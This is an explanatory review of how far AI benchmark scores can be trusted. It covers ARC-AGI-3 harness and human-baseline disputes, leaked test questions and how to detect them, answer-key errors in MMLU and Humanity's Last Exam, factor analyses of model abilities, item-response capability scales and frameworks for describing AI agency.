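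This is a sensible compromise. A person who forgot every thought after each move and kept only a written note would also learn slowly, and none of the human testers had to play that way. The adapter is therefore arguably the fairer condition for comparing models with people. It is no longer useful for comparing models with each other, because scores of 97.5% and 100% are at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is true with the adapter, but the December scores on the Standard harness still range from 49.8% to 81.2%.

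### Disputes about the human comparison

The baseline leaves out everyone who failed. If only two people complete the last level of an environment, the slower of the two sets that level's standard. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is consistent with the 42% of attempts that ended in a full solution. ARC Prize replies that its testers were ordinary members of the public and that using the median reduces the role of luck. Both points are fair, but the median successful player is considerably better than the average tester. A score of 100% therefore requires better performance than "human level" suggests, and Astra probably passed the average tester even with the Standard harness.

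OpenAI also notes that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them or shown their score, so they have no particular reason to save moves. ARC Prize answers that people and models received the same information, and that working out the aim is part of the test. But people also had an incentive to finish quickly, because they earned $5 per solved environment within a limited time, and some restarted levels to find a more efficient solution. Still, Astra later played very efficiently without this reward, so the missing instructions can't have been a serious obstacle for a strong model.

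### A failed forecast about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system that could win the games would still need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. Six months later, Astra, running with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its forecast holds only for brute-force methods. Frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

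Astra's notes suggest that it saved moves by inventing a compact shorthand for each game, which recorded details such as the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced. In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra wrote small programs to search for routes and predict the guards' movements in a maze game. A player that can simulate a game this accurately doesn't need to test moves in the game itself.

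The result also shows how narrow the measure is. Thinking is free in the scoring, so a system can replace actions with computation. Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 environments, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted environment, plus the $5 bonus. (It points out that most of this pays for people's time, and that the electricity equivalent of their brains' energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent.)

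Like scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, action counts also don't show how much a system practiced beforehand. ARC Prize believes companies trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer could similarly generate practice games. The private environments' different mechanics make this harder, but the score can't rule it out. Astra's result is still strong evidence that it can learn new games of this type in very few moves.

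### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a saturated score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that each environment has a tightly limited format, deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and a fixed goal, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Scoring will probably be the hard part, because ARC-AGI-3 relies on a fixed win condition and a count of human actions, and neither transfers easily to a test of invention. The designers would have to recognise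 good ideas they hadn't thought of themselves.

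## How far do leaked questions, wrong answer keys and question format distort scores?

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. Scores on question-and-answer benchmarks such as MMLU can be misleading for other reasons. Leaked questions, which the model may have seen in training, raise scores. Wrong answer keys mostly lower them, and the format of the questions can raise or lower them.

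### How questions leak, and how to detect it

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways test questions can enter training data. A web crawler may copy a public benchmark's files, or pick up its questions from blog posts, teaching material and worked solutions. Practice questions used in later training may closely imitate the test. Some developers deliberately add test questions to do better on leaderboards.

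The simplest check for leaked questions is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Usually only the developer can do this, because few companies publish their training data. The search also misses reworded questions. If a website renamed the units in MMLU's question about daps, yaps and baps and reordered the sentences, the search would probably find nothing, but a model could still learn the calculation from it. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work in which reworded questions escaped such searches and still raised scores.

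Outsiders can test a model for signs of memorisation. A benchmark's questions have no natural order, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones was very likely trained on the file. But this test can't detect questions that appeared individually or reworded in the training data.

BIG-bench's canary string, a unique code in its files, makes both kinds of check easier. Developers can search for the code and drop every file that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the code must have trained on text that included it. However, the canary protects a benchmark only if developers filter for it, and the filter misses questions copied without the code. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data.

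### A freshly written twin of GSM8K

A more direct check is a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty that no model can have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes one for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Paid writers produced 2,108 problems without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks and matching the size of the answers to GSM8K's, the team kept 1,205 problems and called the test GSM1k.

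Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k is therefore, if anything, slightly easier, so harder questions are unlikely to explain a model's lower score on it.

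The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k fairly consistently, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests. Models with larger drops also tended to give GSM8K's exact text a higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But they hadn't only memorised answers, since Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still solved over half of the new problems despite a 6-point drop.

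The leading models' developers may have cleaned their training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, leaks distort scores most on questions that a model could not otherwise answer.

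### How much do leaks change scores and rankings?

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of deliberately including test questions in a model's training data. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 examples that did not include the test questions. A version trained on about as many examples, including three copies of each benchmark, averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the leak raised the model's score from 22% to 40%.

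Yet training the same model on 1.2 million examples without the test questions raised its average more than the leaked questions did, to 61.2%. A parallel test cannot detect the effect of such training, because the model also does better on new questions of the same kind. As with training on look-alike ARC puzzles, the skill is real but may not extend to unfamiliar problems.

The newest large comparison suggests that leaked questions rarely change how models rank against each other. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed the answers of 47 public models to original and paraphrased questions from MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

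To check that their method could detect leaks, they also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. That training raised the models' scores about 19 points more on the original wording than on the paraphrases. One model fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when paraphrases replaced the originals. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

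All 47 public models are now old, and they don't include the largest companies' closed models. A stable ranking also doesn't show how much leaks have raised the models' scores, because it would be just as stable without leaks. The result therefore supports comparisons between models much better than comparisons with people, whose scores on the same questions have not risen through leaks. The rebuilt version of ImageNet led to much the same conclusion.

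### Errors in MMLU's answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 in total. The result, MMLU-Redux, labels each flawed question with one of five types of error:

- **Unclear question.** One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in it.
- **Unclear options.** In some chemistry questions, part of the question has become option A and the original option D is missing.
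- **No right option.**
- **Several right options.** Two options may, for example, be synonyms.
- **Wrong key.** The option marked as correct is not the correct one.

"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Virology is by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong answer key in about a third. The key for one virology question gives sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of these mistakes probably arose when MMLU's makers copied the questions from a textbook's website.

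The same rate of wrong answer keys matters much more for a strong model than for a weak one. If 6% of the keys are wrong and a model never chooses the option wrongly marked as correct, it can score at most 94%, and its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions is its score divided by 0.94.

| MMLU score | Accuracy on sound questions | Share of the model's "mistakes" that are errors in the key |
|---|---|---|
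| 45% | 47.9% | 11% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 24% |
| 92% | 97.9% | 75% |

At 45%, close to GPT-3's score in 2020, the wrong keys hide about three points, and nearly all of the model's mistakes are its own. At 92%, three out of four "mistakes" are correct answers. A rise from 92% to 93% looks tiny, but it would mean that the model had cut its real mistakes nearly in half. (The table is a worst case, because not all of MMLU's flawed questions have a wrong key, and a model can still give the expected answer to an unclear question.)

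### Do the errors change MMLU's rankings?

Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank once they remove the flawed questions. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, rises from eighth to first among the ten models in the new ranking. They report a rise from 16th, but that original rank counts all the models on HELM, a public leaderboard.

Only 43 virology questions remained after the removal. Llama's 93% means 40 right answers, which ties it with three other models, and the models in fifth place got 39 right. Virology scores are a poor basis for comparing models. However, a one-question difference in the worst of 57 subjects is weak evidence about whether MMLU's overall ranking is wrong.

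### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has a much higher error rate, partly because its organisers screened out questions that AI models answered correctly. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 240 pass the screening. These are the 190 sound questions that the models can't answer and all 50 with wrong keys, which the models appear to fail. The share of wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 21% before anyone reviews the questions.

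The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers who were supposed to catch such mistakes spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for literature research, examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using its own AI system for much of the checking, together with independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

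Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting a question as disputed when even one reviewer dissents raises the 18% to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result. The two sides therefore differ mainly about how much disagreement makes an answer wrong.

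In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later rechecked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation attached to an answer, which doesn't affect scoring. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 points overall (from 33% to 43%) and by 38 points where the team had changed the question or answer. This implies about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that could affect the score.

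The other models gained similar amounts, so their order stayed the same except for one broken tie. The new key may agree with leading models too often, because Zhai and colleagues used such models' answers to help find flawed questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which gained about 8 points, no more than its competitors.

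### Wording, option order and answer extraction

Even with sound questions and no leaks, a score depends on how testers ask for the answer. Wang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt typically moved MMLU scores by four or five points. Changes to the questions themselves can matter more. HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. Xiao and Cheng found that models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on a paraphrased version, apparently because the paraphrased endings were harder to tell apart.

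The order of the options affects a model's score if the model tends to choose certain letters. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in any order and chooses A for the rest. If A is right for a quarter of the rest, the model scores 70%, but its score could range from 60% if A is never right for them to 100% if A always is. Testers can reduce this effect by asking each question several times with the options in different positions and averaging the results.

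*Answer extraction*, the step that picks the final answer out of a longer response, is another source of error. The software for GSM1k takes the last number in the response, so if the right answer is 24 and the model ends with "24 eggs, or 2 boxes", it records 2. Zhang and colleagues also had to raise the limit on response length from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models ran out of space before finishing. Correcting badly formatted answers by hand for a selection of models hardly changed the main findings.

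The figures that Gema and colleagues give for MMLU's human sexuality questions probably show a much larger effect of this kind. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 37% on all questions to 94% on the sound ones, and one version of GPT-4 falls from 91% to 43%. Removing flawed questions can't explain either change. Even if Gemini had been marked wrong on every flawed question, about 61% of the questions would have to be flawed to produce its rise, a larger share than in virology. GPT-4's fall would require about 84%, even if it had been marked right on every flawed question.

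The figures for all questions come from HELM, so the two test runs most likely used different setups. One may have blocked answers about sex or failed to read them. A difference of around 50 points between two runs is too large to treat as a difference in knowledge.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions secret makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answers, so they have to trust the organisers. Gema and colleagues, FutureHouse and Alibaba could find errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and keys were public. Tests used on commercial models, such as ARC's semi-private tasks, are also not completely secret.

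Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publishing it lets outsiders look for mistakes, but only after people have used the scores. Humanity's Last Exam has both public and private questions, so a model that does much better on the public ones may have seen them. But the public questions could also be easier, and a private set can contain wrong answers too.

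If a test is regularly refreshed with new questions, they don't have to be kept secret forever, but they must be checked each time. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. In early versions, the software that extracted them mistook conditions in a problem for answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into the questions, so people have to review the results.

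Computers can also generate new versions of existing problems. *VeRA* (2026) reports that all 220 fresh mathematics questions in an expert audit were sound. When the program tried to make problems harder, about a quarter of 2,299 candidates failed the first audit, though most of those passed after repair. Variants that only change the numbers test little that is new, since a model that has memorised the method for one will solve them all. Exams written from scratch are more varied, but a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in score may not reflect a change in the model.

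Correcting a public test keeps most of its content and lets outsiders challenge the corrections. But it takes a lot of expert time and leaves some questions unsettled, such as Alibaba's 689 uncertain items. It also doesn't stop leaks, because the corrected answers are public too. Scores on the old and corrected versions aren't comparable, so measuring progress requires testing older models again, which is impossible once their developers have withdrawn them.

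## Do the benchmarks measure one general ability, many abilities or neither?

A benchmark may not measure what its makers intended, even if its questions are secret and its answer key is perfect. To find out, the makers need to define the ability, choose tasks that represent it, and check that scores rise and fall with it. Many skip at least one of these steps.

### How benchmark makers choose what to measure

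Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in only about half of the benchmark articles they reviewed. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, and then used a language model to screen them down to 522. Twenty-nine experts selected 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each.

| What the articles reported | Share of 445 |
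|---|---|
| A widely agreed definition of what the benchmark measures | 41% |
| A contested definition | 37% |
| No definition | 22% |
| Convenience sampling, at least in part | 39% |
| Random sampling, at least in part | 17% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts only what articles report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never explained why.

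*Convenience sampling* means using whatever data are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because it doesn't allow calculators, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The lack of statistical tests matters most when models' scores are close. On a 100-question test, a model that would get 80% right in the long run typically scores about four points above or below that by chance, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

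The review's eight recommendations include stating what a benchmark's definition excludes, separately testing side skills such as following a required answer format, and drawing items from a defined range of tasks. This advice works well for a narrow skill such as writing database queries. It is much harder to follow for general intelligence because, as with BIG-bench, there is no list of tasks to draw from.

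### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, where a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Their examples are ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers treated as tests of general vision and general language understanding. They do not discuss artificial general intelligence, but their argument applies to it even more strongly, since it covers more than vision or language.

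Raji and colleagues argue mainly that every dataset reflects particular people's choices. GLUE's makers picked its tasks from 30 proposals collected in an informal survey of colleagues. About 45% of the pictures in one version of ImageNet came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A bigger dataset would not solve the problem, because knowledge of the world is unlimited and no collection of it can be complete. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific tasks and other methods, such as analysing a system's errors.

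A test can indicate an ability without containing every use of it. A 50-word vocabulary test, for example, can give a good estimate of how many thousands of words a person knows. If abilities correlate in language models as they do in people, a finite benchmark could be a useful indicator of general ability.

This reply answers the claim that a finite test is useless in principle, but it depends on evidence that models' abilities are correlated. That evidence can cover only the kinds of tasks that someone has tested.

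### Finding common factors in a table of scores

*Factor analysis* is a way to look for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. In this invented example, four models take four tests.

| Model | History | Law | Algebra | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
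| Average | 50 | 45 | 50 | 40 |

C and D beat A and B on every test, so all the tests correlate positively. History correlates perfectly with law, and algebra with coding, but history and law each have a correlation of 0.6 with both algebra and coding.

The whole table can be reproduced from two hidden numbers per model. The first, a general factor, adds 20 points to every score for C and D and subtracts 20 for A and B. The second, a leaning towards words or numbers, adds 10 points to B's and D's scores in history and law and subtracts 10 in algebra and coding. It does the reverse for A and C. D's history score of 80, for example, is the average score of 50, plus 20 from the general factor and 10 from the leaning towards words.

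The share of variance that each factor explains depends on the squares of these shifts. The general factor contributes 20² = 400 and the leaning 10² = 100, so the general factor explains 80% of the variance and the leaning 20%. With real data, the fit is never exact, and the usual equation is:

$$x_{ij} = m_i + \sum_{k} L_{ik} f_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $j$'s score on test $i$, $m_i$ is the test's average score, and $f_{kj}$ is the model's level on factor $k$. The *loading* $L_{ik}$ is how strongly the factor affects the test, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis, a related method, has no error term, and its first component is the one that explains the most variance.

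The same table also fits a description with no general factor, in which each model has a verbal ability and a numerical ability, and the two correlate at 0.6 across models. Both descriptions reproduce every score, so the scores alone cannot show which is right. Findings of one general factor and findings of several correlated factors may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### One dominant factor or several?

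In real data, the largest factor often explains much of the variation in models' scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed scores on 12 tests for 591 models from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families and also found one dominant component. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), however, found three separate factors in 29 models.

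| Study | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | A general factor explains 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | The first component explains nearly 80%, the first three about 97% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Comprehension explains 33%, predicting text 31% and reasoning 17% |

The choice of tests partly explains why the general factor was so strong. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, so they share a format and probably many sources. None measures spatial ability, which broad intelligence tests for people usually include. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the factor. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that model failed. They arrived at their final model, which has a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading,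 by adjusting it to the data.

Burnell and colleagues used a wider range of 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles, predicting the next word in tweets and solving mathematics problems. The correlations between their three factors range from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could account for part of the pattern. Their three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. They also tested only 29 language models, which is very few for this method.

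Their most persuasive evidence for separate abilities comes from *instruction tuning*, further training to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on the text-prediction factor (−0.50). The sample is small and instruction-tuned models differ from others in many ways, but these opposite correlations are hard to explain with a single general ability.

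A general factor describes how the models differ from each other, not how capable they are. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer, so finding one in models does not show that they are highly capable. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which all models score zero cannot correlate with anything. The models could therefore share serious gaps even if one factor explained 100% of the variance.

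### Does the common factor just measure size?

Scores on different benchmarks could correlate across language models even if no single ability underlies them. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Model size could play the same role as age. Models with more parameters, trained on more text, tend to do better at history, algebra and coding alike, even if they use separate mechanisms for each. Scores could also correlate because models learn from much of the same internet text and their developers try to do well on the same popular benchmarks.

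Larger models tend to score higher on Ilić and Gignac's general factor, which correlates with the number of parameters at 0.54, although the gains shrink as models grow. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. But parameter count leaves about 70% of the variance in the general factor unexplained, and it is an incomplete measure of scale because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

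*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, tries to separate model size from ability using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The simplest check is to predict each score from the model's number of parameters and see whether the prediction errors still correlate across tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 before this adjustment and 0.48 after it, so size explains part of the common pattern but not most of it.

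The thesis goes further and calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for size. In its ordinary factor analysis, one factor explains 72% of the shared variance. Its preferred model includes size as a cause of the abilities and allows for scores flattening out near chance and near 100%. In this model, the dominant factor splits into factors that explain 41%, 36% and 14%.

Those figures look like strong support for the claim, but a version of the model without size gives almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. It was therefore the allowance for flattening that broke up the dominant factor. The result is evidence that the strength of a "general ability" depends on how researchers convert percentages into abilities. It is weak evidence that the general factor is only size. (The version with size did better on two measures that penalise complexity, but fitted slightly worse on others.)

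Another result in the thesis is evidence against explaining scores by model size alone. The thesis hid one task at a time and used the weaker 80% of models to learn how to predict the strongest 20%'s scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions based on principal components of the other 18 tasks and 1.16 for the thesis's own method. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information that the number of parameters doesn't. The thesis's method's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

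Shared training data is harder to rule out, because few developers publish theirs. The hundreds of models on public leaderboards are also not independent in the way that hundreds of people are, because many are versions of the same few base models with slightly different further training. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies by comparing names and sizes, but related models with different names would remain. The common factor may exist partly because all models built from a good base model share its strengths.

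### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A model that gets 60% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 40% on a hard test. *Item-response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating ability and difficulty together:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-a(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})\right)}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The number $a$, called *discrimination*, shows how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. For a model one unit above a question's difficulty, the chance is 73% if $a$ is 1 and 95% if $a$ is 3. For multiple-choice questions, a longer version of the formula sets the lowest possible chance at $c$, the probability of guessing right:

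$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + \exp\left(-a(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})\right)}$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the simpler formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which treats a benchmark's score as the chance of a correct answer. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took several benchmarks, as in this invented example, where $a$ is 1 for both tests.

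| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | – | 88% |

If the easy test's difficulty is 0, X's ability is also 0, because X scores 50% on it. Y scores 88% on the easy test, so its ability is two units higher, at 2. Y scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Z scores 88% on the hard test, so its ability is 4. X and Z are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test.

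The example also shows how the method can go wrong. If Y's developers had trained it specially for the hard test and it scored 88% there as well, the method would put that test's difficulty at 0 and Z's ability at only 2. Using many linking models reduces this problem unless they all share the same specialisation.

### What the scale can and cannot mean

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their original scale. (The public index uses different units, and newer models have appeared since.) Only differences between scores are meaningful, because zero is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test in which models choose between two ways of completing a sentence, and a different zero would change every ratio. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-5 is "66% more capable" than GPT-4. According to the formula, the difference of 1.05 corresponds to a rise from about 83% to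 93% on WinoGrande.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. No single benchmark could have shown this, because each one covers a limited range of difficulty. The scale's main advantage is that it can compare models from different years after the older tests have become saturated.

But the formula assumes that each model has one ability, so the scale cannot be evidence that such an ability exists. Ho and colleagues write that one number clearly can't capture a model's capabilities and that they used one for simplicity. The formula's prediction errors show some of what it leaves out. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

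Each available score also has the same influence on the fit, so benchmarks with scores for many models affect the scale more. The estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. The scale includes no people, so no point on it marks human-level intelligence.

### Do scores predict performance elsewhere?

If a score reflects a general ability, it should predict results on tasks it was not calculated from. Ruan and colleagues tested this with agent tasks, in which a model takes several actions towards a goal instead of answering one question. They report that they accurately predicted GPT-4's agent performance from scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that question-and-answer scores help predict performance on other kinds of tasks. Programming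 ability contributed most to the prediction, however, so the type of ability matters as well as the overall level.

Ho and colleagues compared their scale with *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. They used about 60% of the models to find the relationship and the rest to check it. The scale accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%, so combining benchmarks seems to improve the prediction.

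The 85% figure is less precise than it sounds. Because the relationship is exponential, an error of only 0.1 on the capability scale changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%. Both measures also rose over the years, so a model's release date alone would predict much of either. The test models were picked at random, so many of them fall between models used for the fit, and predicting those is easier than predicting the next generation. Ruan and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect because GPT-4 was stronger than all the models they used to make their prediction.

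Agent benchmarks and timed tasks are still tests, with goals and success criteria fixed in advance. There is much less evidence about real use. Researchers know that intelligence tests predict people's school results and job performance because they compared test scores with those outcomes. An equivalent study for AI would compare many models' benchmark scores with the quality of their work for actual users. Only 31% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with any more realistic setting.

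Different uses also require different levels of reliability, which an average score doesn't show. Raji and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. A model could rank first on every benchmark and still be too unreliable for a particular job, such as legal research, where software has invented facts or citations. General scores, like ImageNet scores, are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough for a specific use.

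## Do these benchmarks track only the breadth of tasks?

Two products built on the same language model would get the same MMLU score even if one answered questions in a chat window and the other ran programs, sent emails, placed orders and worked for days before reporting back. The score depends only on which multiple-choice answers the model picks.

This illustrates the *breadth objection*: a benchmark may show how many kinds of task a system can do without showing how independently it acts, how much it can change or how complex a goal it can pursue. Masterman, Besen and colleagues made part of this objection in *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* (2024). They pointed out that a model can answer MMLU and GSM8K questions in one step without any tools, and concluded that such tests are poor proxies for the abilities of *agents*, systems that take actions towards a goal. Their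 description of the tests is accurate, but their conclusion is too strong, because a test can help predict an ability that it doesn't directly measure. Ruan and colleagues, for example, predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from ordinary benchmark scores.

### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They identified four properties that these definitions share to varying degrees:

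- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is the power to affect an environment, and it is greater where the environment matters more to people. A program that executes trades has more of it than one that only recommends them.
- **Goal complexity** grows with the number of steps, choices, subgoals and constraints. Switching off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a country is a complex one.
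- **Generality** is the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scheme for regulators, who need to know more about a system than whether it counts as an agent. They divide each dimension into six levels. Those for generality are:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game |
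| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain |

They rate both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools G.3 for generality, but rate Claude higher on the other three dimensions. If they are right, two systems can be equally general and still differ considerably as agents.

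The levels are coarse, however. G.3 covers everything from a few domains to almost half of them, and reaching G.4 may depend on whether one counts mathematics as a single domain or counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately. The levels also have no pass mark for mastering a task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 paper calls for ways to measure all four dimensions but doesn't mention MMLU, AGIEval, BIG-bench or ARC-AGI. The journal *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), with the same four dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses the dimensions to define agents, but it criticises tests made for agents, not exams. Using the framework to criticise MMLU therefore goes beyond what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote.

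### Performance and generality in *Levels of AGI*

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a classification that separates how well a system does a task from how many tasks it can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of *performance*, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, and *generality*, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels of performance as follows.

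| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Similar to an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level from 1 to 5 can apply to a narrow system or a general one. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a narrow virtuoso, and ChatGPT as an emerging general system.

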